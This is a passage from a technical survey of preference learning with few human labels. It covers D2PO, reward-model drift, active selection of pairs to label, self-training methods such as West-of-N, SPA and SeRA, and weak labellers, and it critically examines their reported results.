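| Word Collector | Many words from a list of 30 | 6.9 | 7.8 |
| Contrastive Distillation | Text that a larger model finds likely and a smaller one does not | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Math Expressions | Correct working, step by step (0 is perfect) | −17.1 | −3.5 |

The weak labels helped on every task, although all their information about the scores was already in the 50,000 labels. They seem to have helped by applying that information to on-policy text, meaning text the generator produces at that point in training. DPO alone trained the generator only on old text.

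The full cycle did better still with far fewer correct labels. Besides the initial 1,600, it used 1,000 to 4,000 correct labels on new text, depending on the task, and 16 or 32 weak labels for each new correct one. Singhal and colleagues compared it with a system that trained the generator on only the correct labels. D2PO reached higher scores on Word Collector and Contrastive Distillation and got to the top score sooner on Unique Nouns. Its advantage on Math Expressions was unclear. In the paper's one example of the difference in labels needed, D2PO reached a score with 100 correct labels that took the other system 300. The paper attributes this example to Word Collector, but the score is about 35 and that task has a maximum of 30, so the figures probably belong to Unique Nouns.

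D2PO also updated the generator many more times, which could have explained its advantage. The researchers checked this on Word Collector by training the comparison system repeatedly on its 4,000 new correct labels. The final score was 12.1 after one pass, 16.2 after four and 2.1 after sixteen. Sixteen passes make 64,000 training examples, as many as D2PO's weak labels on that task. Repeating a small set of correct labels therefore did not work as well as using imperfect labels on new text.

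The experiment also gives some support for keeping the two models separate. When the generator served as its own discriminator, so that weak labels trained both, training failed on Unique Nouns and Math Expressions and went poorly on Word Collector. The researchers suspect that noisy labels impaired the generator's ability to judge. However, this setup did best of all on Contrastive Distillation, where the score is a comparison of probabilities and so resembles the way DPO scores text.

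None of the four tasks measures good writing. For example, one Word Collector output with a score of 18 includes the phrase "generate the best possible data to generate the first best data". The chat experiments, which use a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, are closer to real use, but their results are mixed. With only 500 labels from GPT-4, which cost $60, D2PO raised GPT-4's ratings more than the other methods did. It also did well with 3,000 labels from Eurus, an existing reward model, when Eurus scored the results.

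AlpacaEval is a separate benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The starting model won 7.3% of these comparisons. D2PO won 8.3% with GPT-4's labels and 6.3% with the larger set of Eurus labels, while training on Eurus's labels without D2PO's discriminator gave 10.4%. Singhal and colleagues conclude that optimizing for these labels did no harm on the benchmark, but 6.3% is below the starting model's score. The D2PO cycle seems to raise the score that its labels are based on, whether or not that score matches what a developer wants.

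### Why a fixed discriminator goes wrong

Singhal and colleagues tracked how often a fixed reward model agreed with the correct labels as the generator changed. Although the model was trained on 50,000 labels, its accuracy generally fell, at some points to near chance (50%). The D2PO reward model was trained on at most 5,600 correct labels, but it stayed accurate and sometimes improved. In the Eurus experiment, it was also more accurate than the fixed model early in training, but by a smaller margin.

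For example, suppose readers prefer longer arguments up to about 100 words and shorter ones beyond that, and every argument in the seed set is under 80 words. A reward model that can only reward or penalize length will correctly learn to reward it, so training makes the generator's arguments longer. Once the generator is choosing between 150 and 200 words, the reward model will always favor 200, although readers would prefer 150. A few labels on long arguments would reveal this error, but another 50,000 labels on short arguments would not.

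Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove a general version of this point. With unlimited labels on the original generator's text, training finds the reward model with the lowest possible loss on that text. A different reward model usually has a lower loss on the current generator's text, and more labels on the old text do not change this. The proof matters only if the reward model is too simple to represent human preferences exactly, since an exact model would be the best one for any text. The reward model probably is too simple to represent something as complicated as taste in writing.

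A few fresh labels can quickly improve a discriminator's accuracy. In a small test, Singhal and colleagues took reward models trained on old text and updated them with five labels on newer text. Accuracy rose from 43% to 57% on Contrastive Distillation and from 48% to 56.5% on Unique Nouns, but only from 60% to 61% on Word Collector. Using 50 labels instead of five added almost nothing. The five labels may simply have corrected the direction of one wrong preference, since reversing every prediction of a model with 43% accuracy would also give exactly 57%. The test sets had only 250 pairs, and 57% is still poor accuracy for a discriminator, so these results are better evidence that a few labels can stop a discriminator from being misleading than that they can make it good.

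The way D2PO uses fresh labels probably matters too. It updates the reward model on the new human labels alone, so thousands of old human labels do not outweigh them.

Fresh labels also help correct the mistakes that the discriminator passes on to the generator. If the discriminator overrates official-sounding prose, the generator will write more of it, and the next batch of text for people to judge will contain many examples, though the seed set might have contained hardly any. A frozen discriminator, like the one in style infusion, is never corrected this way.

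A developer who can't afford new labels can reuse the old ones more cleverly. Ackermann and colleagues give each old pair a weight that depends on how likely the current generator is to write its two texts:

weight = (p(A) × p(B)) / (p₀(A) × p₀(B))

As in the drift penalty, p and p₀ are a text's probabilities under the current and original generators. If the current generator is three times as likely to write A and twice as likely to write B, the pair counts six times. Periodically retraining the reward model with these weights produced better generators than standard RLHF and DPO on a summarization task and a chatbot task. The main weakness is that probabilities of whole texts can change by enormous factors, so a few old pairs may get nearly all the weight. The researchers mention ways to flatten the weights, but these make the correction less exact. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant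 Reward Models* (2025) describes another approach, continually adapting the reward model to the generator's current responses, which made the generator improve faster.

*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found, however, that training a generator with DPO on its own outputs did not always work well, and that text from a more distant source sometimes worked better. The researchers point to the diversity and quality of the responses as separate influences. The case for on-policy text is therefore stronger for the discriminator's training labels than for all of the generator's training text.

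### Which pairs should people label?

If people can judge only a few pairs in each round, choosing those pairs well might greatly reduce the number of labels needed. The largest reported reduction is in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, where Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with fewer than 20,000 labels and matched what standard RLHF achieved with 200,000. As in D2PO, the labels train a reward model, whose scores then train the generator on additional text. Versions without a reward model were not competitive.

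For each prompt, the generator writes 16 responses, which make 120 possible pairs. The reward model has 100 small networks attached to it, and each one predicts the outcome of every pair. The system then requests a choice on the pair where these predictions vary most. If three networks all predict a 50% chance that the first response wins, a label will provide little information. If they predict 10%, 50% and 90%, the average is the same, but a label will show that some of them are wrong. On a question about whether a comment was positive or negative, the predictions varied least for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and most for the pair "positive" and "Neutral."

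Part of the tenfold saving comes from using fresh text rather than from this selection, because standard RLHF in this comparison used labels only on the original model's text. A larger reward model trained on human feedback simulated the choices, and 20,000 choices is still more than many projects have. The paper projects a thousandfold saving at a million choices by extending its curves well beyond the data.

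Simpler rules have given less consistent results. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues for labelling pairs with nearly equal scores, because their outcome is hardest to predict. D2PO used a similar rule for most of its tasks, but Singhal and colleagues found that the rule generally did about as well as picking pairs at random. One reason may be that a small score difference can mean either that the discriminator has yet to learn about a pair or that the two texts really are equally good.

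In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite idea of choosing pairs with a large difference in quality. They collected responses from 30 language models, used several rules to pick one pair per prompt, and had another language model judge each pair. They then trained generators with DPO and, separately, reward models on the resulting datasets. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, in points out of 100.

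| How the pair was chosen | Generator, average of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Greatest uncertainty about which response is better | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Two responses that are both likely to be the best | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| Always a large Qwen model against a small one, with no judge | +13.7 | +10.0 |

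The generator did better with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the best selection rules than with 60,000 chosen at random. It learns what to do differently from the contrast between a good and a bad answer, so it learns very little from two good ones. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full dataset without active selection. Random choice was competitive for them, and choosing by uncertainty alone beat it by only 1.9 points, slightly less than the 2 points the researchers treat as meaningful.

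As the last row of the table shows, assuming that the large Qwen model always writes the better answer produced the best generators, without any judgements. This works because the benchmarks measure general ability, such as mathematics and following instructions. The result may not apply to style, because a large model's text is not necessarily more persuasive to a particular group of readers. A rule that favours large differences in general quality may also pick pairs that reveal little about those readers' taste.

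Large differences are also harder to find when all the candidates come from one generator. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested selection in this setting with models of up to 7 billion parameters. The method first picked the prompts on which the generator was least certain what to write, then the pairs with the largest difference in the scores implied by DPO. This gave almost no improvement in win rate over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. The judges were again AI models.

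Selection did prevent some failures. In one harmlessness experiment with Gemma-2B, a small model, choosing pairs at random lowered scores on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points because some runs collapsed, while selection left them unchanged. But the study tried only one selection method and trained the generator directly on the chosen pairs. It did not test whether selection helps when training a separate reward model, which is what Asghari and colleagues used it for.

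People can also spend their time correcting weak labels instead of labelling new pairs. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft, has a language model label the whole dataset and trains a reward model on the result. It then finds pairs where the reward model disagrees with its own training label or supports it only weakly. It automatically reverses the labels with the strongest disagreement, sends other doubtful pairs to people, and retrains on the corrections together with the labels that seem reliable. On two public datasets, this matched the accuracy of full human labelling with 6–7% of the human effort. For a collection of 100,000 pairs, that is still 6,000 to 7,000 labels, about the size of a whole seed set.

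Unlike D2PO, RLTHF lets weak labels into the discriminator's training data and relies on people to remove the bad ones. This should work well for scattered errors, because they conflict with the pattern in the other labels. But if the language model consistently prefers longer texts and the audience does not, the reward model will learn the same preference, and its scores will match the wrong labels. Those pairs will look safe, so people will rarely see them. Xu and colleagues ask people to check a sample of the safest-looking labels before the corrections begin, but the sample covers less than 0.1% of the data.

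## What happens when a model is trained on its own labels?

Self-training involves no human labelling after the seed set, unlike RLTHF, in which people corrected doubtful weak labels. The discriminator labels new pairs, trains on those labels together with the human ones, and may repeat this several times. Moorjani and colleagues avoided self-training. Any improvement from it has to come from something other than new human judgements.

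### Why self-labels add so little

Suppose a discriminator gives text A a probability p of beating text B. Call the label q, where 1 means that A is better, 0 means that B is better, and values in between express doubt. The Bradley–Terry loss is then

loss = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

and its gradient with respect to the score difference s(A) − s(B) is simply p − q. Training moves the score difference the opposite way, so a negative gradient raises A's score relative to B's. If the discriminator's own probability serves as the label, q equals p, the gradient is zero and nothing changes.

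Most methods round the probability to a label of 0 or 1. If p is 0.6, the self-label is always 1 and the gradient is always 0.6 − 1, or −0.4. Training then makes the discriminator more confident that A is better, whether or not people would agree. Human labels can correct the discriminator. If only 30% of people prefer A, their labels give a gradient of −0.4 three times in ten and +0.6 seven times in ten. The average is +0.3, which lowers the discriminator's probability towards 30%.

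The gradient also shrinks as confidence grows. At p = 0.99 it is −0.01, one-fortieth of its size at p = 0.6. When a discriminator trains on all its own labels, the pairs it is least sure about therefore influence it most, and those are the pairs it most often labels wrongly.

*Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a textbook result that training a model on all of its own labels leaves its performance unchanged. For unrounded labels, this follows because the gradient is zero. Training on a rounded label doesn't reverse which text the model ranks higher in that pair, but it can change the ranking in other pairs, because the same parameters score every text.

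For example, suppose a discriminator has learned from the seed set that the audience prefers arguments with evidence. In a large pool of new arguments, the ones with evidence also tend to have a calmer tone. After training on its own labels, the discriminator will reward a calm tone too, so it can now rank two arguments that both lack evidence. This helps if the audience likes a calm tone. But if the arguments with evidence are also longer, the discriminator will learn to reward length as well, and nothing in the labels shows which of these traits the audience actually prefers.

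Methods that benefit from self-training therefore usually make another change, such as keeping only the labels most likely to be right, using on-policy text, or taking the labels from a more accurate kind of discriminator.

### The best and worst of 64

Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) did all three in *West-of-N*, and their experiment is the most direct test of the worry about dilution. They trained on half of a set of about 64,000 human judgements of Reddit summaries. For each post in the other half, they ignored the human label and had their generator write 64 new summaries. A discriminator trained on the first half picked the best and worst of these, and the pair joined the training data with the best marked as preferred. The final reward model trained on equal numbers of human-labelled and self-labelled pairs.

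The discriminator that did the labelling, called the teacher, takes two summaries as input. A tournament finds the best and worst of 64 summaries. The teacher first compares them in 32 random pairs, then compares winners with winners and losers with losers until one of each remains. This takes 94 comparisons, instead of the 2,016 needed to compare every pair. The model trained on the results, called the student, scores each summary separately, as reinforcement learning requires.

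| Training data for the reward model | Held-out accuracy | Held-out accuracy, clearest human choices | Win rate of its pick from 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the human labels | 70.9% | 78.0% | 85.2% |
| The same, plus self-labels on two random summaries per post | 70.2% | 76.6% | 85.0% |
| The same, plus the best of 64 against a random one | 69.5% | 76.1% | 87.0% |
| The same, plus the best of 64 against the worst | 72.5% | 79.7% | 90.4% |

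The second row, plain self-training, shows slight dilution. Adding as many self-labels as human ones lowered held-out accuracy by 0.7 points, and by 1.4 points on the clearest human choices. When the self-labeled pairs were the best and worst of 64 summaries, the same procedure raised accuracy by 1.6 points. Pace and colleagues report that this worked at least as well as adding the other half of the human labels. They suspect that the new summaries helped because they came from the generator itself, while the human labels compared summaries that the generator was very unlikely to write.

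The accuracy figures are based on human choices, and the win rates on another model's judgments. Each reward model picked the summary it scored highest out of 64, and the judging model compared that pick with an ordinary summary from the same generator. The judging model was trained on separate human preferences and matched people's choices about 71% of the time. The two measures can move in opposite directions. In the third row, pairing the best summary with a random one lowered accuracy but raised the win rate.

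A simple calculation shows why extreme pairs have better labels. Suppose that summary quality and the teacher's errors follow independent bell curves, and that the teacher is right on 72.5% of random pairs, its actual accuracy here. Its highest-scoring summary out of 64 will then be better than its lowest-scoring one more than 99% of the time. Pace and colleagues found the same trend when they checked the labels with GPT-4, which agreed more often as they sampled more summaries. When they sampled the most, the self-labels looked more accurate than even the clearest human ones.

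However, accurate labels don't remove systematic errors. If all of the teacher's errors in this calculation come from overrating long summaries, the preferred summary is also the longer one in more than 99% of the selected pairs. A student could then match nearly all of the labels by looking only at length, even though nearly all of them are correct. Human labels on summaries of mixed length would have to correct this, which is one reason to keep them in the training data.

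### What the guarantee requires

Pace and colleagues also prove that the preferred text in a selected pair is truly better with probability at least 1 − 2ε, where ε is the largest error in the teacher's probabilities. As the number of samples grows, the teacher's probability for the selected pair becomes at least as high as for any other pair. If people are certain to prefer one text in some pair, the true probability for that pair is 1 and the teacher's is at least 1 − ε. The teacher's probability for the selected pair is then also at least 1 − ε. The true probability for the selected pair can be at most ε lower than the teacher's, so it is at least 1 − 2ε.

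With ε at 0.1 the guarantee is 80%, and at 0.25 it is 50%, no better than chance. The bound must hold for every possible pair, so a single strange text that the teacher badly overrates is enough to make ε large. Sampling many texts and keeping the highest-scoring one also makes finding such a text more likely. The team saw no sign of this with 64 samples, but the proof uses an unlimited number.

The proof also assumes that there is a pair of texts for which everyone prefers the same one, and that the generator can write both. This is reasonable for summaries, where one of the two can be plainly false, but less certain for style. If people choose the better text at most 90% of the time, even on the clearest pair, the guarantee falls to 0.9 − 2ε.

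### A better teacher, or a better use of the same one?

The student's final accuracy of 72.5% equals the teacher's on the same dataset. Both learned from the same human labels, but the teacher compares two summaries directly, which tends to be more accurate than scoring each one separately, as the student does. The student's whole gain in accuracy could therefore come from learning to match a more accurate type of model. This is useful to a developer who needs a score for reinforcement learning, but it may do little for one whose discriminator already takes both texts as input, as in style infusion.

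Teachers that score each summary separately still gave gains, though smaller ones, so the teacher's format is not the only thing that matters. Gains were also smaller with weaker teachers, such as the one for Anthropic's helpfulness data, which was 66.9% accurate. Small seed sets may therefore benefit less, because a teacher trained on less data would probably make more mistakes. Even half of the Reddit data is about 32,000 judgements, twice the number of argument pairs in style infusion and about 15 times the number of quotation pairs.

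Keeping only the self-labelled pairs where the teacher was most confident raised both accuracy and win rates further. Dropping the pairs that the generator was least likely to write raised accuracy less but produced better picks from 64 candidates. Earlier research had found that filtering human labels by confidence made reward models worse. Pace and colleagues suggest that the results differ partly because filtering leaves fewer human labels, while new self-labels are easy to make. They add that a doubtful pair can still be informative when a person labels it. The gradient argument supports this, since a human label on a doubtful pair can correct the model in a way that the model's own label cannot.

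### Keeping only the confident labels

Sampling 64 texts per prompt takes a lot of computing. Labeling ordinary pairs and discarding the labels below some level of confidence takes less. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) did this for simulated robots, with a reward model that learns to predict which of two short clips of movement a teacher prefers. The method keeps the model's label for a new pair only if the model gives the preferred clip a probability above 0.99, or above 0.999 on three of the tasks.

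On a task where a robot arm opens a window, SURF needed 400 comparisons to match training with the true reward, while the same system without SURF's additions needed about 2,500. Self-labels account for only part of this reduction, because SURF also creates extra training examples by cropping clips and keeping the original label. In a separate test on a walking task, each technique helped on its own, and using both worked best. The advantage was greatest with only 50 or 100 comparisons.

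SURF was tested under unusually favourable conditions. The "teacher" was a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, so its labels contained no errors or differences of taste. A confidence threshold of 0.99 makes sense in that setting. When people agree with each other only 70–75% of the time, a discriminator with realistic confidence would rarely reach 0.99, and a developer would have to accept much weaker labels or keep almost none. Even with error-free labels, lowering the threshold to 0.95 hurt SURF on the walking task. Cropping also has no safe equivalent for text, because cutting a sentence from an argument can remove its best point.

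Park and colleagues note that training on rounded labels also makes the model's predictions more confident. They regard this as a benefit, and it often is when the labels are right. But more pairs will then pass a fixed confidence threshold later in training, even if the model has not become more accurate.

He and colleagues tried confidence thresholds on text. They started with a mixture of eight public preference sets containing about 700,000 pairs and hid most of the labels. They first trained Gemma-2B on a quarter of the labels and the larger Llama3-8B on a sixteenth. Each model then labelled the remaining pairs, kept those where its confidence was at least 0.8, and trained on them together with the human-labelled pairs. They ran this cycle of labelling and training three times. A third model, PairRM, was already a reward model, and they trained it only on its own labels.

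The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, which has four categories. According to He and colleagues, the "hard chat" category tends to favor simpler answers, while the ordinary chat category favors longer ones.

| Model and test | Before self-training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Trained on all the original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, average | 52.4% | 55.3% | 62.2% | 62.5% | 65.8% |
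| Gemma-2B, hard chat | 36.0% | 37.1% | 37.1% | 35.7% | 37.5% |
| Llama3-8B, average | 68.8% | 79.0% | 82.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% |
| Llama3-8B, hard chat | 40.8% | 52.9% | 64.0% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| PairRM, average | 58.0% | 68.7% | 69.0% | 70.1% | – |
| PairRM, hard chat | 53.3% | 43.2% | 38.4% | 43.0% | – |

The averages improved a great deal, and Llama3-8B came within about two points of its score when trained on all the labels. Some of the improvement may come from repetition, because each round also trained the model on the human-labelled pairs again. The main comparison lacks a run that repeats those pairs without adding self-labels. PairRM had no labelled pairs to repeat and still gained 12 points, so repetition can't explain all of the gains.

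The hard chat scores are more worrying because a score below 50% is worse than guessing, which suggests a systematic error rather than a lack of knowledge. PairRM fell from slightly above 50% to 43%, so training on its own labels seems to have strengthened a preference for longer answers. Gemma-2B already had this problem after training on the original labels, and self-training did not fix it. The problem largely disappeared in Llama3-8B. The researchers attribute the difference to size, reasoning that a small model has less capacity to learn when a long answer is better and when a short one is.

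Most of Gemma-2B's improvement came from the safety and reasoning categories, where it gained 22 and 15 points. A model's training before any preference data may already cover a good deal about correct sums and harmful requests, and self-training could make the model apply this more consistently. That earlier training is less likely to cover what a particular group of readers finds persuasive.

The results do not support one objection to thresholds. After three rounds of self-training, Gemma-2B was much more confident, but its probabilities were also more realistic when He and colleagues checked them against the hidden labels. It had been underconfident before. A generator trained on its new labels scored 2.29 out of 10 with GPT-4 as the judge, against 1.76 for one trained on labels from before self-training. Still, the human-labelled portion held 175,000 pairs for Gemma-2B and about 44,000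 for Llama3-8B. The team warns that a model with too few human labels may start with bad labels and pass the errors on.

### Generators that judge their own writing

A generator trained with DPO can also act as a discriminator, because DPO gives every text a score of β × log(p/p₀). *Spread Preference Annotation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses this score to label the generator's own text. The method, now called SPA, was first called Selfee. It starts with DPO on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public set with GPT-4 labels. Three more rounds of training follow, using 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 new prompts. In each round, the generator writes two answers to every prompt, the answer with the higher score is labelled as preferred, and the generator is trained on the resulting pairs.

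The score compares the current generator with the model from before any preference training, so an answer wins if training has raised its probability more than its rival's. If training on the 2,000 seed pairs made well-organized answers more probable, well-organized answers will win, and the next round will make them even more probable.

DPO also avoids the weak gradients that confident self-labels usually give. In each round, it measures scores relative to the generator at the start of that round, so every score difference begins at zero and every probability at 0.5. The first gradient is −0.5 for every pair, however confident the label. As a result, self-labels have a much stronger effect on training, including the ones that are wrong.

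To limit the damage, SPA treats the least confident 10% of labels in each round as only 90% certain. It judges confidence with an exaggerated version of the current generator, made by extending that round's changes a little further. These precautions had a modest effect on AlpacaEval win rates, shown in the table. The length-controlled rate estimates what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long.

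| Training of Mistral-7B | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 7.6% | 4.7% |
| DPO on 2,000 pairs | 9.0% | 7.7% |
| Self-labels added, no precautions | 14.4% | 19.9% |
| Full SPA | 15.4% | 21.1% |
| Zephyr (DPO on the whole of UltraFeedback) | 11.8% | 10.0% |

SPA beat Zephyr with about a thirtieth of the original labels. But Zephyr never trained on its own text, so the comparison shows the value of SPA's whole procedure rather than of its labels alone. SPA also improved a version of Mistral that had no seed pairs, raising its length-controlled score from 10.1% to 11.6%. Some of the gain from self-training must therefore come from what is already in the model rather than from the preferences in the seed set.

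The difference between the two win rates suggests that response length explains part of the gain. The raw rate was below the length-controlled rate before self-training and well above it afterwards. The pattern is stronger with Llama3-8B, where SPA raised the raw rate by 9.5 points over DPO on the seed set but the length-controlled rate by only 0.9. Controlling for length therefore removes nearly all of the apparent gain.

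The gain from self-labelling also depended on the number of seed pairs. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 6,000 seed pairs, using two rounds of self-labelling. After length control, SPA led DPO trained on the same pairs by 2.5, 4.7, 7.2 and 7.2 points, respectively. Self-labelling seems to have added more when the seed set was good enough to guide the generator, but its lead did not grow between 2,000 and 6,000 pairs. With three different random samples of 2,000 pairs, the final rate ranged from 13.8% to 16.4%, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

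The choice of comparison model also affected the results. The team ran the second round from the same first-round generator, using several labelling methods. The usual SPA score raised the length-controlled rate from 10.6% to 15.1%. Comparing the current generator with the previous round's gave 13.7%, and using the current generator's probabilities with no comparison model gave 12.8%. A text can be probable because it is short or bland, and dividing by the earlier model's probability removes much of this effect.

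*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) describes a training loop in which a text's reward is its log probability under the current generator. The loop trains on the difference between two texts' rewards instead of rounding it to a winner and a loser. This removes the errors that rounding causes, but the loop's basic effect is to make probable texts more probable. That can help when a model's most likely answer tends to be its best one, as it might be in arithmetic. For style, though, the most likely wording may be what a developer wants to change.

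### Selecting old pairs as well as making new ones

*SeRA* (Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2025) combines self-labelling with a clean-up of the original data. It measures the margin by which the current generator scores the preferred text above the rejected one. It keeps the 70% of original pairs with the largest margins, which removes many pairs where the generator scores the rejected text higher. To replace the other 30%, the generator writes several answers per prompt, and its highest-scoring answer is paired with its lowest-scoring one, much as in West-of-N.

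Much of the benefit came from selection. On Anthropic's data, a 1.1-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 63.0% after repeated DPO, 65.4% with selection alone and 66.1% with new pairs added. On Reddit summaries, the figures were 59.6%, 61.0% and 62.7%. With selection, the small model's scores were less closely linked to length but followed GPT-4's ratings about as closely as they did without it. The opposite seems to have happened with SPA. This result suggests that self-labelling need not exaggerate length if the original pairs stay in the mixture and selection removes misleading ones.

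SeRA has a drawback when the original labels reflect an unusual taste. If the audience and the generator rank a pair differently, the pair will have a small or negative margin, and SeRA will tend to drop it. That pair may be the most useful one in the seed set for a developer trying to teach that taste, and a small seed set has few pairs to spare.

Ko and colleagues tested different mixtures of original and new pairs with the total held constant. Replacing 30–70% of the original pairs worked better than using only original pairs or only new ones. They then kept the selected 70% of the original pairs and added new ones. Results improved until there were twice as many new pairs as pairs in the original dataset, then dipped slightly at three times as many. They suggest that the generator's biases or repetitive answers may explain the dip. For Mistral-7B, SeRA's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was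 19.5% with the total held constant, about the same as the 19.7% for repeated DPO. With the larger number of new pairs, SeRA's win rate was 27.3%.

### Labelling one text at a time

Most collections of text contain single answers rather than pairs. Lee and colleagues label each of these answers as good if its score is above a threshold and bad if it is below. The score is based on the average log probability of the words in the answer. During training, their system estimates how the scores of preferred and rejected texts in the human pairs are distributed, and sets the threshold where it would misclassify the fewest of these texts.

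They prove that a threshold can, with high probability, separate all the preferred texts from all the rejected ones, but only if the two groups' average scores are very far apart. With 611 pairs and a 95% guarantee, the proof requires a gap of about nine standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves and the preferred text scores higher in 75% of random pairs, the gap is only about one standard deviation, and the best threshold would mislabel nearly a third of the texts. The theorem supports the idea of using a threshold, but it is little help in predicting how many labels will be right in practice.

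The system gives all the weight to human pairs at first and gradually shifts it to the self-labelled answers. The human pairs' weight can fall as low as their share of the data, which is 2.9% for 611 pairs and 20,786 single answers. This schedule dilutes the human labels, although the human pairs continue to set the threshold. The gradual shift had a small effect. With 611 pairs, Mistral-7B reached a length-controlled win rate of 26.7% with the schedule and 26.0% with equal weights throughout.

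Those 611 pairs are 1% of UltraFeedback. With the same pairs, the best rival method, SPA, scored 18.2%, and even with ten times as many pairs no rival scored above 19.1%. The method had no such lead on Llama3-8B with 611 pairs, where it scored about 15%, the same as the approach of He and colleagues. With 6,113 pairs it scored 20.7%, against 16.7% for the best rival.

Much of the gain may come from the extra answers rather than their labels. The answers are from UltraChat, a collection of good chatbot conversations, and training makes the ones above the threshold more probable. When a user asks how to sew on a button, for example, a rival system gives two vague sentences, while the system trained on these answers gives numbered steps much like those in an UltraChat answer about sewing on buttons. As with the news sentences in style infusion, the main experiments don't include a run on the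 same texts with shuffled labels, which would show how much the labels contributed.

Lee and colleagues tested self-labels on a small task in which GPT-2 had to learn to prefer the shortest of ten words to the longest, using 10 labelled pairs and 1,000 unlabelled words. With correct labels, the threshold method reached 84% accuracy, against 76% for the best rival. When the team swapped the labels on half of the pairs, which left no information about which word was better, the method still reached 76%, compared with 59% for its best rivals.

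Accuracy above 50% cannot have come from those labels, except by luck, although the researchers present the result as robustness to errors. GPT-2 may have started with a slight preference for short words, which tend to be common, and training on its own labels would have strengthened it. That preference happened to match the rule in the test. If the rule had favored long words, the same process might have driven accuracy below 50%. With 100 pairs and half of the labels swapped, accuracy was only 56%, perhaps because the larger number of contradictory labels kept the initial preference from growing as much.

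### Do more rounds help?

The gains from self-training usually shrink with each round. Gemma-2B's average on RewardBench rose by 7 points in the second round and 0.3 in the third, and PairRM made most of its progress in the first round. In both cases the unlabelled pairs stayed the same from round to round, so later rounds could only change which of them passed the threshold. For Gemma-2B, the number of pairs that passed had stopped growing by the third round.

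New text in every round can keep the model changing, but the changes aren't always improvements. Kim and colleagues write that SPA's length-controlled win rate rose consistently, but their tables give 16.2% after two rounds and 15.4% after three, while the raw win rate rose from 19.9% to 21.1%. If these figures come from the same run, the last 30,000 prompts mainly made the answers longer. The drop in the length-controlled rate is small compared with the variation between seed samples, but it fits the pattern in the Llama3-8B results.

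In West-of-N, Pace and colleagues trained a generator with their improved reward model, then trained the next reward model on new summaries from that generator. With repeated rounds, the reward model was less accurate on held-out human choices than after a single round, but its picks from 64 summaries kept improving, according to the rater. Pace and colleagues argue that the accuracy test is out of date because it uses summaries unlike those the generator now writes. That is plausible, but the rater was trained on the same sort of old summaries, so its ratings of the new ones may be unreliable too. Fresh human labels on the new summaries would show whether the picks had improved.

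Several methods are designed to stop errors from building up between rounds. SeRA mixes the margins from the current round with those from the previous one, with a 30% weight on the older margins. Weights between 10% and 50% worked best. *ConsistRM* (2026) applies a similar idea to reward models that write out their judgements, combining the current label for each pair with the average of all its earlier labels. Averaging should remove errors that vary from round to round, but it can't remove a steady preference for long answers, because every round will produce the same wrong label.

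*PerSPL* (2026), a method for learning individual users' preferences, separates the rounds further by starting each one with a randomly reset reward model, so that earlier errors survive only in the labels. It also uses only human-labelled comparisons to estimate how reliable a score is, which prevents the model's own labels from directly inflating the estimate. However, the reward model also trains on human-labelled comparisons and will probably do better on those than on new ones. A developer with a few thousand pairs could avoid this by keeping a few hundred out of training and using them to choose the threshold and to stop when another round no longer helps.

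## Are labels from another model better?

Labels from another model can correct a discriminator's mistakes if that model's training covers something about good writing that the seed set does not. This is often plausible, because a seed set of a few thousand pairs leaves out a great deal. The discriminator's own labels can't correct its mistakes, because the same parameters produce both.

Suppose the discriminator and an outside model are each right on 70% of pairs and their errors are independent. The outside model corrects the discriminator on 21% of pairs (0.3 × 0.7) and contradicts a correct judgement on another 21%, so replacing the discriminator's labels with the outside model's gains nothing. But the two models agree on 58% of pairs, and on those they are right 84% of the time. This advantage shrinks if they tend to make the same mistakes. If both overrate long texts, for example, they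 will often agree on a wrong label. If they err on exactly the same pairs, they agree on every pair and are right on only 70%.

An outside model can also introduce biases that the discriminator did not have, such as a preference for long answers or bullet points. Researchers have tried to limit this by training the labeller on the seed set, replacing it with simple rules, or constructing pairs in which the better text is known in advance.

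### Small labellers trained on human preferences

Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, used a labeller with only 125 million parameters, about the size of the style infusion discriminator. They took 100,000 pairs from Anthropic's data and trained the labeller on the human labels for half of them. They then used it to label the other half and trained a larger generator on these weak labels with DPO. For comparison, they trained the same generator on the human labels for that half.

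They judged the results mainly by "gold reward", the average score that a separate reward model gives to the generator's answers. The weak labels scored higher than the human ones for all seven generators they tried, which had between 1.3 and 13 billion parameters. For the smallest generator, they also varied the number of human labels available to the labeller:

| Human labels used to train the labeller | Gold reward, weak labels on the remaining pairs | Gold reward, human labels on the same pairs |
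|---|---|---|
| About 6,000 | 4.31 | 4.37 |
| About 12,500 | 4.72 | 4.74 |
| About 25,000 | 4.78 | 4.69 |
| About 50,000 | 4.84 | 4.63 |

In the first row, which is the most relevant to small seed sets, the weak labels nearly matched the human ones. But in the last column, the generator in the first row scored lower than the one in the last row, even though it had about 94,000 human labels and the other had 50,000. The paper does not explain this.

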